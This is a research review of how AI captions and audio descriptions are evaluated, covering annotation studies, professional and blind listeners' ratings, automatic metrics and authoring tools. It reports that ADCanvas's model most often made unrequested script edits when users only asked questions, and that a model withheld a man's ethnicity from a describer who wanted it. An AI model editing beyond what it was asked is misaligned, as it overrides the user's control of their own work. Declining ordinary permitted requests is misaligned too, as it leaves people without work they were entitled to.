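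Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 windows contain a factual error and 20 contain an omission, and that the two are unrelated. Four windows then have both, 16 have only a factual error, 16 have only an omission and 64 have neither. Annotators reject the 36 windows with either problem. Among those, only 4 of the 20 windows with an omission have a factual error, but all 16 without an omission do, because otherwise they would have been accepted. Anyone using a database of corrected captions that leaves out the captions needing no correction can wrongly conclude that the two are related.

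Several other plausible ideas failed too. Models didn't make more errors towards the end of a clip, as the share of rejected windows fell slightly from 31.6% in the first quarter to 27.1% in the last. Models with longer summaries didn't have more of them rejected. The ranking of models by summaries was similar to the ranking by windows, with a correlation of 0.83 across all 172 clips. An early analysis of 73 clips had given a correlation of −0.03, which was only noise.

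### Marking the wrong words

Annotators can also mark the exact words that are wrong. Nakada and colleagues did this for HLVC, a dataset of 1,167 pairs of videos and captions. They took 2,000 clips from two existing datasets and had two models describe each in one sentence. Annotators decided whether a caption contained a hallucination, marked the words responsible, and then replaced or deleted as few words as possible. In one example, the caption says a man is playing a cello, but the instrument is a bassoon, so the annotator only has to mark the instrument and can keep the rest of the sentence.

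This record is more precise than a rejected window, and a tool could use it to highlight doubtful words for an editor. It can't show omissions, because an omitted detail has no words in the caption to mark.

Accuracy can be misleading for a system that looks for hallucinated words, because most words in a caption are correct. Before any special training, VideoLLaMA2.1 classified 79.1% of the tokens correctly but found only 1.4% of the hallucinated ones, because it marked almost no words as hallucinated. Precision and recall on hallucinated words reveal this problem.

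In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of machine translation, annotators marked each error and its severity but not its type. This was faster than a standard method that also records types, and the quality was comparable. But the number of errors marked depended heavily on the annotators. One group marked 0.45 errors per passage, and another group using the same method marked more than twice as many. Error counts from different teams therefore can't be compared directly.

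### How far annotators agree

In *Models See Hallucinations*, Liu and Wan (2023) measured how well annotators agreed on the factual accuracy of video captions. Three graduate students independently rated each paragraph for factual accuracy, judged whether each sentence contained an error and marked the wrong words. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

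| Videos | Paragraph | Sentence | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday activities (ActivityNet) | 0.741 | 0.647 | 0.564 |
| Cooking (YouCook2) | 0.783 | 0.766 | 0.688 |

Agreement fell as the unit became smaller. Two people can agree that "in the school" is unsupported, yet one may mark the whole phrase and the other only "school". The students had detailed instructions, and the researchers checked their work several times along the way, so a less supervised team might agree less. The models that wrote the captions made errors in 57.0% of their sentences, and many of those errors were obvious. Subtler errors in current captions may be harder to agree on.

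CaptionBench has no comparable figure because it had no independent second annotation. The checkers could see the annotators' work and changed the verdict on only 20 of 1,143 summaries. That gives a kappa of 0.961, but Khedia and colleagues point out that it measures how rarely the checkers intervened. Two people working separately would almost certainly disagree more often.

The choice of annotator seems to have mattered. After the researchers removed chance variation, rejection rates had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across annotators and 7.1 points across models. Some of the variation between annotators may come from the clips and models they reviewed, since the assignments were not balanced and two people reviewed 34% of the captions. The large gaps between Qwen3.8-27B and the top four models remained after an adjustment for this, but the variation between annotators is another reason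 not to rank models that are a few points apart.

A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by having every annotator review captions from the same mix of models, without knowing which model wrote each one, and by giving a random share of the captions to two people who can't see each other's work. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), another translation study, adds a check by having annotators revise existing error marks, some of which were their own. If annotators change a colleague's marks much more often than their own, the annotators are probably applying different standards.

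## How professionals and blind audiences judge AI audio description

An accurate caption can still fail as audio description (AD), which also has to use the names the audience knows, fit between lines of dialogue and select what matters to the story. Blind listeners can't check the description against the picture, so they may not notice a wrong name or action until the plot stops making sense.

### Three moments from *Bargain Hunt*

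*Bridging the accessibility gap?* (Braun, 2025) compared AI descriptions of *Bargain Hunt*, a BBC programme about antiques, with the BBC's own. One AI system, the University of Oxford's AutoAD-Zero, used a video model to describe the clip in detail and a language model to condense that description into one sentence. The other used Google's Gemini in two similar steps.

| BBC describer | AutoAD-Zero | Gemini (shortened) |
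|---|---|---|
| Girls playing lacrosse. | Samantha and Rachel run determinedly, trying to get the ball. | Women play lacrosse on a green field. |
| A giant wooden spoon. | Tom holds a frisbee and talks to Alex. | Two young men in red polo shirts inspect a wooden bowl and spoon. |
| Thomas looks closely at the watch through a loupe. | He adjusts his glasses. | A man in a blue blazer inspects a small metal object on a chain. |

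AutoAD-Zero's video model mentioned only two women playing lacrosse, so the names came from the language model, which never received the clip. In the second clip, the video model apparently mistook the bowl for a frisbee but did mention the spoon. The language model kept the frisbee and dropped the spoon, the only thing the BBC describer mentioned.

Gemini made no obvious mistake about the bowl and spoon, but its full sentence is 22 words long and the BBC's is four. For *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)*, Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues (2026) told models to write at most three words per second of silence. At that rate, Gemini's sentence needs a pause of about seven seconds.

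The clips come from a University of Surrey study for the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), a British charity. According to RNIB's *Exploring AI-generated audio description*, the researchers compared descriptions from three models with professional AD for over 160 short segments from BBC factual series. They analyzed the language, collected feedback from blind and partially sighted people, and informally consulted professional describers.

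The AI sentences were often fluent, but many were inaccurate or poorly connected to their context. They often misidentified people or referred vaguely to objects, and some descriptions were too detailed for the time available. The blind and partially sighted participants welcomed AI descriptions if that meant more described programmes, but all of them wanted a person to review the text. RNIB's summary gives no error rates or scores, so it shows which faults occurred but not how often. The study covered only factual programmes, which RNIB considers low-risk because their visual storytelling is fairly simple.

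### Professional describers on film scripts

Films are harder because a listener has to follow the same characters for an hour or more. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) had two professional describers judge scripts for films in German and Italian, one describer per language. The researchers report five films, but their appendix lists eight titles.

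The human scripts came from SWISS TXT, a subsidiary of the Swiss public broadcaster. The AI scripts came from an adapted version of Shot-by-Shot, which works in two steps like AutoAD-Zero. It also gives the video model information about camera shots and which actors' faces appear. One version used GPT-4o for both steps, and the other used two small open Qwen models. Both received the start and end times of the human descriptions, so the study doesn't test whether a model can find the right moment for a description.

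The describers worked for SWISS TXT but had not worked on these films. They watched short clips, each with three consecutive descriptions, because some errors (such as repetition) show up only in context. They didn't know who or what had written each description, or that human scripts were among them. They rated each description from one to five stars and chose from 24 error tags covering content, language, coherence and characters. The sample had 240 descriptions per source in each language.

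| Script | Errors per description | Average stars | Given one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, human | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5% |
| German, GPT-4o | 1.1 | 2.4 | 30.0% |
| German, Qwen | 1.5 | 2.0 | 40.0% |
| Italian, human | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.7% |
| Italian, GPT-4o | 2.6 | 2.0 | 32.9% |
| Italian, Qwen | 3.5 | 1.8 | 47.9% |

The Italian describer never gave five stars, even to the human scripts. Rios and colleagues report an average of 4.1 for the German human scripts, but that figure seems to include 32 translations of foreign dialogue that they say they excluded. Those translations got one star because they weren't audio description. Without them, the published star counts average 4.5, which is the figure in the table.

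### Which errors were common and which were costly

The published shares of each tag make it possible to work out how many descriptions had each error.

| Error | German: human | GPT-4o | Qwen | Italian: human | GPT-4o | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | 1.9% | 24.6% | 40.8% | 2.9% | 25.8% | 29.2% |
| Wrong character | 0.5% | 12.1% | 14.6% | 1.3% | 10.8% | 22.1% |
| Action credited to the wrong person | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 15.4% | 29.2% |
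| Bad description of a character | 0% | 4.2% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 22.5% | 36.3% |
| Ungrammatical or not fluent | 4.3% | 11.7% | 19.2% | 7.5% | 40.4% | 53.3% |
| English phrasing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% | 21.3% | 35.0% |

GPT-4o got an action wrong in about a quarter of its descriptions in both languages, but it made more than twice as many errors overall in Italian as in German. Much of the difference came from language errors and from how it referred to characters. The models do seem to have written worse Italian than German, since phrases translated too literally from English are fairly easy to recognize. In the third row, the Italian describer found 37 GPT-4o descriptions that had the right characters but confused who did what, while the German describer found one. This gap is harder to explain, but the two describers may have used the tags differently.

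Rios and colleagues calculated how much lower the average rating was when each type of error was present. In Italian, the largest drops were for bad character descriptions (1.28 stars), descriptions that made no sense or were unrelated to the clip (1.27), and actions credited to the wrong person (1.23). In German, the largest were for missing names (1.91), wrong actions (1.73) and gaps in context (1.56), such as saying that a man closes a car door without having said that he got in.

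Two of the German figures are weak. The one for missing names is based on five cases. The one for gaps in context depends on a tag that the describer used inconsistently. When the describer tagged the same descriptions a second time, agreement with the first round was close to chance (a kappa of 0.04). The figure for wrong actions is better supported, with 161 cases and a kappa of 0.45.

Missing on-screen text had the smallest effect in both languages (0.32 stars in Italian and 0.57 in German), and missing content lowered the German ratings by only 0.77. But these figures compare descriptions with and without a given error, and a bad description often has several errors, so they don't show how much correcting just one would raise the rating.

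### How far the film results reach

Because each language had only one describer, a low rating could reflect a strict judge or a bad script. Comparing sources within a language is safer, because the same person judged all three without knowing which was which. Both describers also gave fairly consistent star ratings when they judged the same descriptions twice (kappa of 0.80 in German and 0.72 in Italian).

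The describers saw only short clips of each film. A pronoun that is clear to someone who has watched from the beginning can look ambiguous in a clip, which may explain why missing names made up 13% of the errors in the Italian human scripts. The error definitions also follow SWISS TXT's guidelines, which probably gave an advantage to scripts written to those guidelines.

Newer models have replaced all of those in the study. *Update on research into the (im)possibilities of AI* (2026) reports a repeat test by Scribit.Pro, a company that sells AD services. Its earlier research had found reasonable results for documentaries and serious limitations in drama. When Scribit.Pro compared two versions of ChatGPT on the film *Rintje*, version 5.2 described actions more clearly than 4o and repeated itself less. It still left out on-screen text, the opening titles and what the characters looked like.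 The comparison covers only one film and Scribit.Pro has a commercial interest in the subject, but it suggests that newer models make fewer errors than GPT-4o did in the study.

### Studies with better ratings

Other researchers have reported results that look much more favorable. In *VideoA11y*, Li, Padmanabhuni and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4V selected frames from each video and a prompt with 42 guidelines for describers. They conclude that its descriptions were better than novices' and comparable to trained people's in clarity, accuracy, objectivity, descriptiveness and user satisfaction.

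The "trained people" were four members of the research team who followed the same 42 guidelines. In one study, 47 sighted crowd workers rated both kinds of description for 47 YouTube videos. In another, seven professional describers chose the better description for each of the same videos. In a third, 40 blind and low-vision people compared the AI descriptions with descriptions by novices instead. None of these studies compared AI descriptions with a professional script.

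When a video already had a human annotation, the system could also give it to GPT-4V with the frames, for the model to correct and expand. That is a sensible way to produce descriptions, but it doesn't show what the model can do with the video alone.

Li and colleagues also left out some of the hardest parts of audio description. They started with 154 guidelines and dropped those they could not express in a prompt, including those on sound and on character relationships already revealed in the story. According to Venugopalan and colleagues, the clips were about ten seconds long and the method ignored the audio. Descriptions of such clips don't have to keep names consistent through a plot or fit between lines of dialogue.

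*ADx3* (Do, Barajas and colleagues, 2026) tested longer videos. Seven sighted accessibility specialists each watched ten YouTube videos of 1.5 to 5 minutes. GenAD, an AI drafting system, described each video three times, using a different model each time. The specialists rated each description from 1 to 5, where 3 meant adequate with minor issues.

| Criterion | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL |
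|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.05 | 4.01 | 3.78 |
| Objective, unbiased language | 4.41 | 4.56 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy | 3.94 | 3.94 | 3.63 |
| Timing and placement | 3.97 | 3.79 | 3.69 |
| Choice between using a pause and stopping the video | 3.84 | 3.67 | 3.37 |
| Choice of what to describe | 3.76 | 3.61 | 3.43 |

The models did best on neutral language and worst on editorial decisions. They also did worse on entertainment videos than on educational ones (3.87 versus 4.27 for GPT-4o). Some specialists thought the drafts were about as good as a novice's, while others said they were not comparable to professional audio description. Do and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to say which model is best.

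### Why GPT-4o got 4.05 in one study and 2.4 in another

Both studies used a five-point scale, but the task and the comparison were different.

| Study | Videos | AI compared with | Judges who could see the video | Blind or low-vision judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rios and colleagues | Passages from films | Professional scripts | 2 professional describers | None |
| Surrey and RNIB | Short BBC factual segments | Professional scripts | Researchers | Yes, number not given |
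| Li and colleagues | Short online clips | Novices and four trained team members | 347 crowd workers, 7 professional describers | 40 |
| Do and colleagues | Ten YouTube videos | Other AI versions | 7 accessibility specialists | None |

Reading human scripts as well probably led describers in the film study to rate the AI ones lower, since someone who has just read a good sentence about one clip is likely to be harder on a vague sentence about the next. The specialists in the GenAD study saw only AI versions, so their scores show whether a draft met a written standard but don't measure how far it fell short of a professional's description.

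A single score for a whole video can also hide many errors. Professional describers in the MTG-AD dataset wrote a median of 3.4 descriptions per minute, or about ten for a three-minute video. GPT-4o made 1.1 errors per description in German, and at that rate ten descriptions would contain 11 errors. A specialist might still give the descriptions an accuracy score of 3 or 4 if most of the content is right. GenAD may well have made fewer errors than the film system, but the ratings can't show how many.

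Characters in the GenAD videos were easier to name than those in a little-known Swiss film. The videos included trailers for *Star Wars* and *Frozen*, and the system received each video's title and summary along with the transcript. It correctly named Rey and Olaf, whom the models probably knew from training. GenAD could also pause the video when a description was too long to fit, which broadcast AD can't do.

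### Fitting the words into the pauses

To test timing, someone has to turn the text into speech and play it with the video. Venugopalan and colleagues, most of them at Google, did this for MTG-AD, a set of 433 YouTube videos averaging five minutes. Two teams, each with a sighted and a blind professional, wrote the human descriptions. The sighted writer drafted the text and fitted it to the pauses, and the blind partner checked whether the story made sense from the sound alone. The teams found that 92 of the 557 candidate videos had no room for audio description.

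The researchers tried four prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and read the results aloud with a synthetic voice at 1.2 times normal speed. With a simple prompt, the descriptions filled only 41% of the available silence. When the researchers added guidelines for describers, the model wrote more than would fit in the silence, and its descriptions overlapped with 59 seconds of speech per video. A timestamped transcript cut the overlap to 21 seconds, and a word limit for each pause cut it to 13.

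The professional scripts also overlapped with speech for 7.5 seconds, although their writers had fitted them to the pauses. The cause may be the synthetic voice or errors in the transcript's start and stop times for speech. Small differences in overlap are therefore weak evidence of which script is better.

With the best prompt, newer models differed widely in how they timed their descriptions of 101 test videos. Gemini 3.5 Flash's descriptions overlapped with speech for only 0.26 seconds, partly because they were short and filled 45% of the silence. The Qwen models' descriptions filled 72% to 94% of the silence but overlapped with speech for 30 to 52 seconds. GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 mini and two older Claude models placed descriptions 20 to 65 seconds away from the events they described, compared with 2 to 7 seconds for the Gemini and Qwen models. A true description that comes 20 seconds late can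 mislead a listener as badly as a false one, and a test that compares only the text would not detect the delay.

### What blind listeners can and cannot judge

Blind and low-vision listeners are the best judges of whether a description makes sense without the picture, interrupts the soundtrack or repeats what they can already hear. They also notice gaps that sighted describers overlook. One specialist told Do and colleagues how a blind quality controller had noticed that the describers of a long video of a baby gorilla did not explain what gorillas look like until very late.

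A blind listener usually can't tell whether a plausible statement is true. If the description says that Tom is holding a frisbee when he is holding a bowl, the listener has no way to notice the error unless someone on the soundtrack mentions the bowl. When blind people rate accuracy, they are therefore rating whether the narration sounds plausible and consistent. This also applies to the accuracy ratings from the 40 blind and low-vision participants in VideoA11y.

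For the MTG-AD listening test, Venugopalan and colleagues recruited seven blind or low-vision people who regularly watch YouTube. Each heard four videos twice, once with the professional description and once with Gemini 2.5 Flash's, in random order and without knowing which was which. They preferred the professional version in 15 of 28 comparisons (53.6%). Both versions got high ratings, and the professional one scored significantly higher only on satisfaction and perceived accuracy.

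This is encouraging for AI descriptions of online videos, but it doesn't show that they are as good as professional ones. The 28 comparisons came from only seven people, and even if all of them were independent, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. The video player also cut off any description when someone in the video began to speak, so listeners never heard the AI talk over dialogue, though they did hear sentences end abruptly.

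Sighted people can check for false statements, missed events and bad timing, so a test needs both sighted and blind people. A tester could also ask blind listeners what happened in the video and have sighted people check the answers. If listeners report a frisbee that wasn't in the video, the description misled them, even if they rated it highly.

### Automatic measures made for audio description

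Several measures for audio description compare the AI description with the human one. CRITIC checks whether the AI description mentions the right characters. This requires working out whom each pronoun refers to, and Rios and colleagues note that good software for that exists mainly for English. LLM-AD-Eval uses a language model to rate how well the two descriptions match.

Xie, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Shot-by-Shot*, added an action score. It splits the human description into single actions and replaces names with pronouns, so "Chandler dials the phone, then hurriedly hangs up" becomes "He dials the phone" and "He hurriedly hangs up". For each action, it finds the sentence or phrase in the AI description that is closest in meaning, and gives extra credit for the same verb:

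action score = 0.8 × similarity + 0.2 × verb score.

The verb score is the highest similarity among phrases that use the same verb, or zero if there are none. If the closest phrase has a similarity of 0.60, the action score is 0.60 when that phrase also uses "dials" and 0.48 when no phrase does. Because most scores fall between 0.25 and 0.75, Xie and colleagues subtract 0.25 and double the result, which gives 0.70 and 0.46.

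To check their action score, Xie and colleagues had people rate from 0 to 3 how well a description captured a given action. For single sentences, the score correlated at 0.81 with these ratings, compared with 0.80 for GPT-4o as a judge and 0.41 for the word-overlap measure CIDEr. So the score is good at detecting whether a text includes an action from the human script. The ratings don't cover whether the rest of the description is true or useful, and Xie and colleagues give no comparable figures for CRITIC or LLM-AD-Eval.

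These measures can miss some of the errors that professionals dislike most. The action score ignores names and doesn't penalize extra actions, even invented ones. CRITIC checks who appears, but not who does what. If Anna looks at Ben and the description says that Ben looks at Anna, it can still get full marks on both measures. Errors of this kind went with a drop of 1.23 stars in the Italian ratings.

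All three measures also depend on what one describer chose to mention. Xie and colleagues had their system write five versions of each description and kept the one with the best average of CIDEr and action score. On a set of film clips, CIDEr rose from 26.3 to 38.4 and the action score from 28.4 to 35.7. Some of that gain is automatic, because they chose the versions using the same two measures. The CRITIC score, which they did not use to choose, rose only from 47.8 to 49.2.

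Venugopalan and colleagues checked each description against a list of important events instead of a human script, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the list. The professional scripts scored 0.73 on this measure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the best prompt, scored 0.76. The researchers found that the list left out small actions the human writers had noticed, such as a truck braking, so the professionals got no credit for them.

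Their timing measures agreed better with people's ratings. Across 42 rated videos, sighted viewers tended to give worse ratings for audio problems when there were more seconds of overlap (a correlation of −0.47), and worse ratings for gaps when silences were longer (−0.42). Scores from a Gemini judge that was given the video had a correlation of 0.58 with blind listeners' ratings of how descriptive the text was.

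The judge's accuracy scores had a correlation of −0.26 with blind listeners' ratings when it compared the AI text with the human script and 0.24 when it used the video. Venugopalan and colleagues present this as an improvement, but with 28 ratings, neither figure is reliably different from zero. Even a high correlation would show only that the judge's scores match listeners' impressions of what sounds accurate, so validating an accuracy score requires people who can see the video.

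## Why studies of authoring tools report observed correctness

Some professional audio describers are blind, and a video model can tell them what is on screen while they write. In *ADCanvas*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 blind or low-vision creators try a tool built for this. Users can ask questions about a video, have the model draft or change a script, and edit the text themselves with a screen reader. The study is mainly about how people work with the tool, but it includes a count of the model's errors, which someone choosing a model could easily mistake for an accuracy score.

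### What the ADCanvas figures count

Each participant had about 70 minutes to work on three clips: a two-minute recipe for mug cake, a one-minute film about a man surrounded by objects that look like faces, and 72 seconds of a climate documentary. Gemini 2.5 Flash replied to their requests. Two of the authors reviewed the 202 responses separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Error | Errors | Responses | Share | 95% interval |
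|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action or reply that didn't match the request | 18 | 134 | 13.4% | 8.7% to 20.2% |
| False information in the answer to a visual question | 4 | 68 | 5.9% | 2.3% to 14.2% |
| Either | 22 | 202 | 10.9% | 7.3% to 15.9% |

The observed correctness for visual questions is therefore 94.1%. This is the share of answers the researchers judged correct among those that came up while people used the tool.

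Li and colleagues give no intervals. Those in the table come from the Wilson formula, which suits small counts better than the simpler one used earlier for accepted captions. For an observed share p of n responses, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96. With 4 errors in 68 answers, this gives 8.2% plus or minus 5.9 points, or about 2% to 14%. At the low end, a describer who asks 50 questions gets one false answer. At the high end, the describer gets seven.

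Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the 68 answers as independent. They came from 12 people, an average of 5.7 each, and all were about the same three clips. The study doesn't report how the errors were spread. If answers to the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.93, and the 68 answers would carry about as much information as 35 independent ones. The range would then be about 2% to 19%.

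The count also leaves out most of what the model wrote for the scripts. The researchers looked for false information in answers to visual questions, but judged other responses by whether they matched the request. A model that drafts a full script on request therefore makes no error under these definitions, even if one of the lines is false. The count also excludes the ready-made script that participants checked in their first task, because it wasn't a response to any of their prompts.

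The two groups add up to 202, so each response apparently went into only one. But the paper's example of a mismatch is a question about the video that led the model to edit the script, and the paper doesn't explain whether such a response belongs with the visual questions.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how complete the descriptions were. One participant noticed that the ready-made script for the recipe jumped to a finished cake. He asked the model about the baking and learned from its answer that both cakes had spent 50 to 60 seconds in a microwave, an instruction that appears on screen as text. He then had the model add it to the script. Without that instruction, a blind cook wouldn't have known how long to bake the cakes, but the error count doesn't include omissions from ready-made scripts.

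The test was also fairly easy. The researchers chose clips with little dialogue and clear pauses so that people could concentrate on writing. The participants chose the questions, and a single frame is enough to answer many of the published examples, such as the color of a watch or whether a mug has writing on it. Blind users are unlikely to ask about an event if neither the soundtrack nor the model's output hints at it.

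### Why the researchers did not compare models

Li and colleagues write that they "report observed correctness from in-situ use" and did not benchmark accuracy systematically. They call for research that compares models on this work. However, they also write that their count demonstrates high accuracy in answering visual questions, and 68 answers about three easy clips cannot establish this. All four authors have Google affiliations, and the model is Google's.

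The researchers didn't compare models mainly because they wanted to know how an AI assistant changes the way blind creators work, what makes such a tool hard to design, and what its users think of it. They also write that their contributions don't depend on any particular model.

There are probably other reasons, which these studies mention only in part or not at all. One is that conversations are hard to repeat. Cheema, Seifi and Fazli (2025), in *Describe Now*, tested a tool that describes the current moment of a video when a blind viewer presses a key. They generated every description in advance, partly because a model's output can change each time. This gave all the participants the same text. Researchers can't do this with a conversation, because each question depends on the last answer. If two models answer the first question differently, their users will probably ask different second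 questions, and the two conversations soon have little in common.

New models also come out faster than studies can be published. *Describe Now* reported results for GPT-4 Vision in July 2025, and the ADCanvas paper reported results for Gemini 2.5 in April 2026. A ranking of models from either study would soon have been out of date. The finding that people dislike unrequested edits will probably last longer.

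References also take a long time to write. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) found that novices took an average of 38 minutes to describe a two-minute cooking video from scratch, and that time covers only one description, which nobody has checked. Researchers who let people bring their own videos can't prepare references in advance.

Public benchmarks would avoid this problem, but they test other tasks. One ADCanvas user asked the model to condense a wordy line to fill a two-second gap, and to say how the batter's texture had changed since the flour went in. Of the 22 errors in the study, 18 were failures to do what the person had asked. A caption benchmark with one fixed prompt would rarely reveal such failures.

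Researchers who compare models seldom involve users, so neither group makes the missing comparison. Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Trust in Vision-Language Models* that the likely reasons are cost, logistics and the ethical demands of research with people.

### What real requests reveal

The best reason to observe real use is that some errors occur only there. ADCanvas's most common fault was changing the script when the user had only asked a question. One participant said, "Whoa...I did not tell you to do that." A sighted writer might see the text change, but someone using a screen reader may not find out until they reach that line again, and by then they may have lost wording they had chosen carefully.

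Real use also shows when a reply fails the person who asked, even if it contains no false information. A professional describer asked about the ethnicity of the man in the short film, because he considers ethnicity crucial for representation. The model declined to say, but when he asked about skin tone instead, it answered "light to medium". A count of false answers would not include the refusal, even though the model had withheld information he thought the description needed.

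Another participant objected to a draft sentence even though it was factually correct: "Optional chocolate chips are added and stirred into the batter." He wondered how chocolate chips could look optional. The word came from on-screen text, and he changed the line to make this clear. Describers are supposed to report what is visible, and the original line read like the describer's own inference.

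Ten of the 12 participants gave ADCanvas the top score of 7 for usefulness, and the other two gave it a 6. These ratings don't measure correctness. Many blind creators had previously needed a sighted partner for this work, so a tool could deserve such ratings even if it made a fair number of mistakes.

### Errors that editors leave in place

Watching people use a tool can also show what happens to an error after the model makes it. Do and colleagues gave 30 novices drafts of two qualities, both written by GPT-4o. The prompt for the plain drafts was "describe the scene". The better drafts came from GenAD, the system that accessibility specialists rated in the study described earlier. GenAD adds professional guidelines, the transcript and the descriptions of previous scenes to the prompt. Each novice described one video from scratch and edited two drafts of each kind.

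Editing took about 14 minutes for a GenAD draft and 31 for a plain draft. People deleted an average of 1.1 descriptions from each GenAD draft and 11.3 from each plain one. Most deletions in both groups removed repetition. The researchers found no case of anyone deleting a description from a GenAD draft because it was false.

Editors corrected few false statements in the GenAD drafts, but they missed others, so the edits alone undercount the errors. The draft for an origami video included an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video shows a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. The draft for a neuroscience lesson described a circle around the center of a neuron, but the circle surrounds the center of one section of the neuron. Two of 15 editors changed that line, and only one of them made the location more precise.

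This is a serious problem for anyone who estimates accuracy from a tool's edit log. Twelve of the 13 logs would record the 45-degree turn as correct. The CaptionBench annotators' job was to find errors, and a second person checked their work. Volunteers want to finish a description, so the text they leave alone is much weaker evidence that a model was right.

Omissions survived as well. Both drafts for a fritter recipe left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder.

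| Starting point | Final descriptions with the baking powder |
|---|---|
| No draft | 14 of 16 |
| GenAD draft | 5 of 8 |
| Plain draft | 1 of 6 |

Do and colleagues focus on the plain draft and suggest that people who have a lot to correct may overlook even obvious omissions. With so few people, the difference between the two drafts could be chance. The difference between starting with no draft (14 of 16) and editing either kind (6 of 14) is less likely to be chance. Most people noticed the baking powder when they had to decide for themselves what to describe, and having a draft seems to have made them less likely to notice it.

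The draft's wording also influenced what people wrote. The plain draft for a clip from *Tangled* called Rapunzel "the woman". One participant added that she hides behind a clothes hanger, which the draft had left out, but still called her "the woman". Editing could also introduce errors. The GenAD draft for the fritters mentioned chili sauce, a detail from the video's YouTube page that editors couldn't see in the tool. The video shows a red sauce but never identifies it, and one editor changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup".

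The researchers found these cases by close inspection, so the cases don't show how often novices miss errors. The participants were new to audio description, and professionals might catch more errors. Do and colleagues did not evaluate the finished descriptions, so the study can't show which starting point led to the most accurate result.

### Acceptance, trust and accuracy in three other tools

In *DescribePro*, Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues (2025) had nine professional and nine novice describers revise scripts with help from GPT-4o. The study measured the tool's usability, how much people changed the text, and how often they accepted the model's revisions. Professionals accepted 72.8% of the revisions and novices 60.1%.

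Many of the requests were about style or length, so these percentages are not accuracy scores. A describer who asks for a shorter sentence may accept the new version even if both versions name the wrong object, or reject a true sentence because it sounds clumsy. One professional worried that editors would miss inaccuracies because it is harder to keep track of a text they didn't write.

*Describe Now* does report a check of its model's descriptions. The model described every second of seven short videos at two lengths, which makes somewhere between 700 and 1,500 descriptions. The paper calls the accuracy high and the errors few but doesn't give an error count, although checking the descriptions was most of the work needed to produce one.

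The researchers left the model's errors in to see how they would affect the 20 blind and low-vision participants. In a cooking video, the model began calling pork ribs chicken wings partway through, and one blind participant complained that it "kept saying pork was chicken". Another blind participant doubted a correct description of a dog until hearing a dog mentioned in the video's soundtrack.

Cheema, Elahimanesh and colleagues (2026), in *ViDscribe*, came closer to measuring accuracy in everyday life. Eight blind people used the tool on at least five days in a week, with YouTube videos they chose themselves, and asked a total of 66 questions, which Gemini 3 Pro answered. For each question, two authors checked that moment in the video and judged whether the picture could answer the question and whether the model's reply was accurate. The questions were real and covered a wide range of footage,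 but 66 answers from eight people leave about as much uncertainty as the ADCanvas count. *ViDscribe* doesn't report a similar check of the tool's descriptions of the 81 videos.

The participants also rated the accuracy of the answers, giving an average of 3.27 out of 5. Chiatti and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which depends on what a system can do, from trust, which is the user's perception of it. The researchers' check of the answers measures trustworthiness and the participants' ratings measure trust, so a study needs both to find out whether people trust a tool too much or too little.

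ViDscribe also shows why observed correctness depends on the tool as well as the model. For each question, the tool sent Gemini only the current frame and a few frames around it, so some people had to rewind or rephrase. The tool sometimes failed on questions that also required the soundtrack, such as who spoke a certain line. The same model might have answered more of these questions in a tool that sent it the whole scene with sound.

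### Asking the same model again

Blind ADCanvas users didn't simply trust the model. They checked its claims, but mostly by asking it more questions.

One participant asked twice for as much detail as possible about the same scene. Both answers described a man in bed with dark curly hair, a white T-shirt and a "sorrowful grimace". This agreement makes a random error less likely, but it's weak evidence that the description is true, because both answers came from the same model and the tool had included the first in the conversation history. If something in the frames caused an error the first time, it could easily cause the same error again. If 6 of every 100 answers were false and the model repeated five of those six when asked again, discarding every answer that changed would still leave five false ones.

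The tool also sends the current script with each question, so the model can end up checking the draft against itself. When the participant with the chocolate chips asked where they were described as optional, the model's answer cited line 43 of the script. The model's answers included the words "CHOCOLATE CHIPS OPTIONAL" from the picture only after he realized that the first reply didn't help and asked whether there was any text on screen. If line 43 had been wrong, a less careful user could have taken the first reply as confirmation.

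Li and colleagues found that participants took extra detail in an answer as a sign that the draft was right. This is risky because a model can elaborate on a mistake as fluently as on a fact. *ViDscribe* cites earlier research in which people placed high trust in longer descriptions whether or not they were accurate.

A better check would use a new conversation without the script, and a question that doesn't suggest the answer, such as "What is in the man's hand?" instead of "Is there a hand holding a spoon?" A model from another developer would be more independent, though it may misread the same frames. A sighted person is still the safest check for a detail that the plot or a recipe depends on.

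### A proposal: replaying real requests on several models

A study could collect real requests and send them to several models, which would combine the realism of observed use with the fairness of a benchmark. The proposal below makes assumptions about numbers and time that a pilot should test.

1. The tool logs each request with everything the model received: the video, the timestamp, the selected line, the script and the conversation so far. Users give consent and can withhold private videos.
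2. The researchers send the same material to every model. Each model also gets a working copy of the script editor, so that it can make unrequested edits. For each clip, every model also drafts a full script.
3. Before anyone reads the drafts, a sighted person lists what the clip shows. A blind describer then marks the facts that the audio description needs.
4. Sighted raters watch the clips and score the output in random order, without knowing which model produced it. They mark false claims in the answers and drafts, and needed facts that are missing from the drafts.
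5. The report gives the difference between models with an interval that allows for several requests about the same clip and from the same person.

Suppose the developers want to compare their current model with two possible replacements. On 10% of visual questions only the current model gives a false answer, and on 4% only a given replacement does. The sample-size formula given earlier, corrected for two comparisons, gives 360 independent questions. With five questions per clip and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the developers need about 500 questions from 100 clips.

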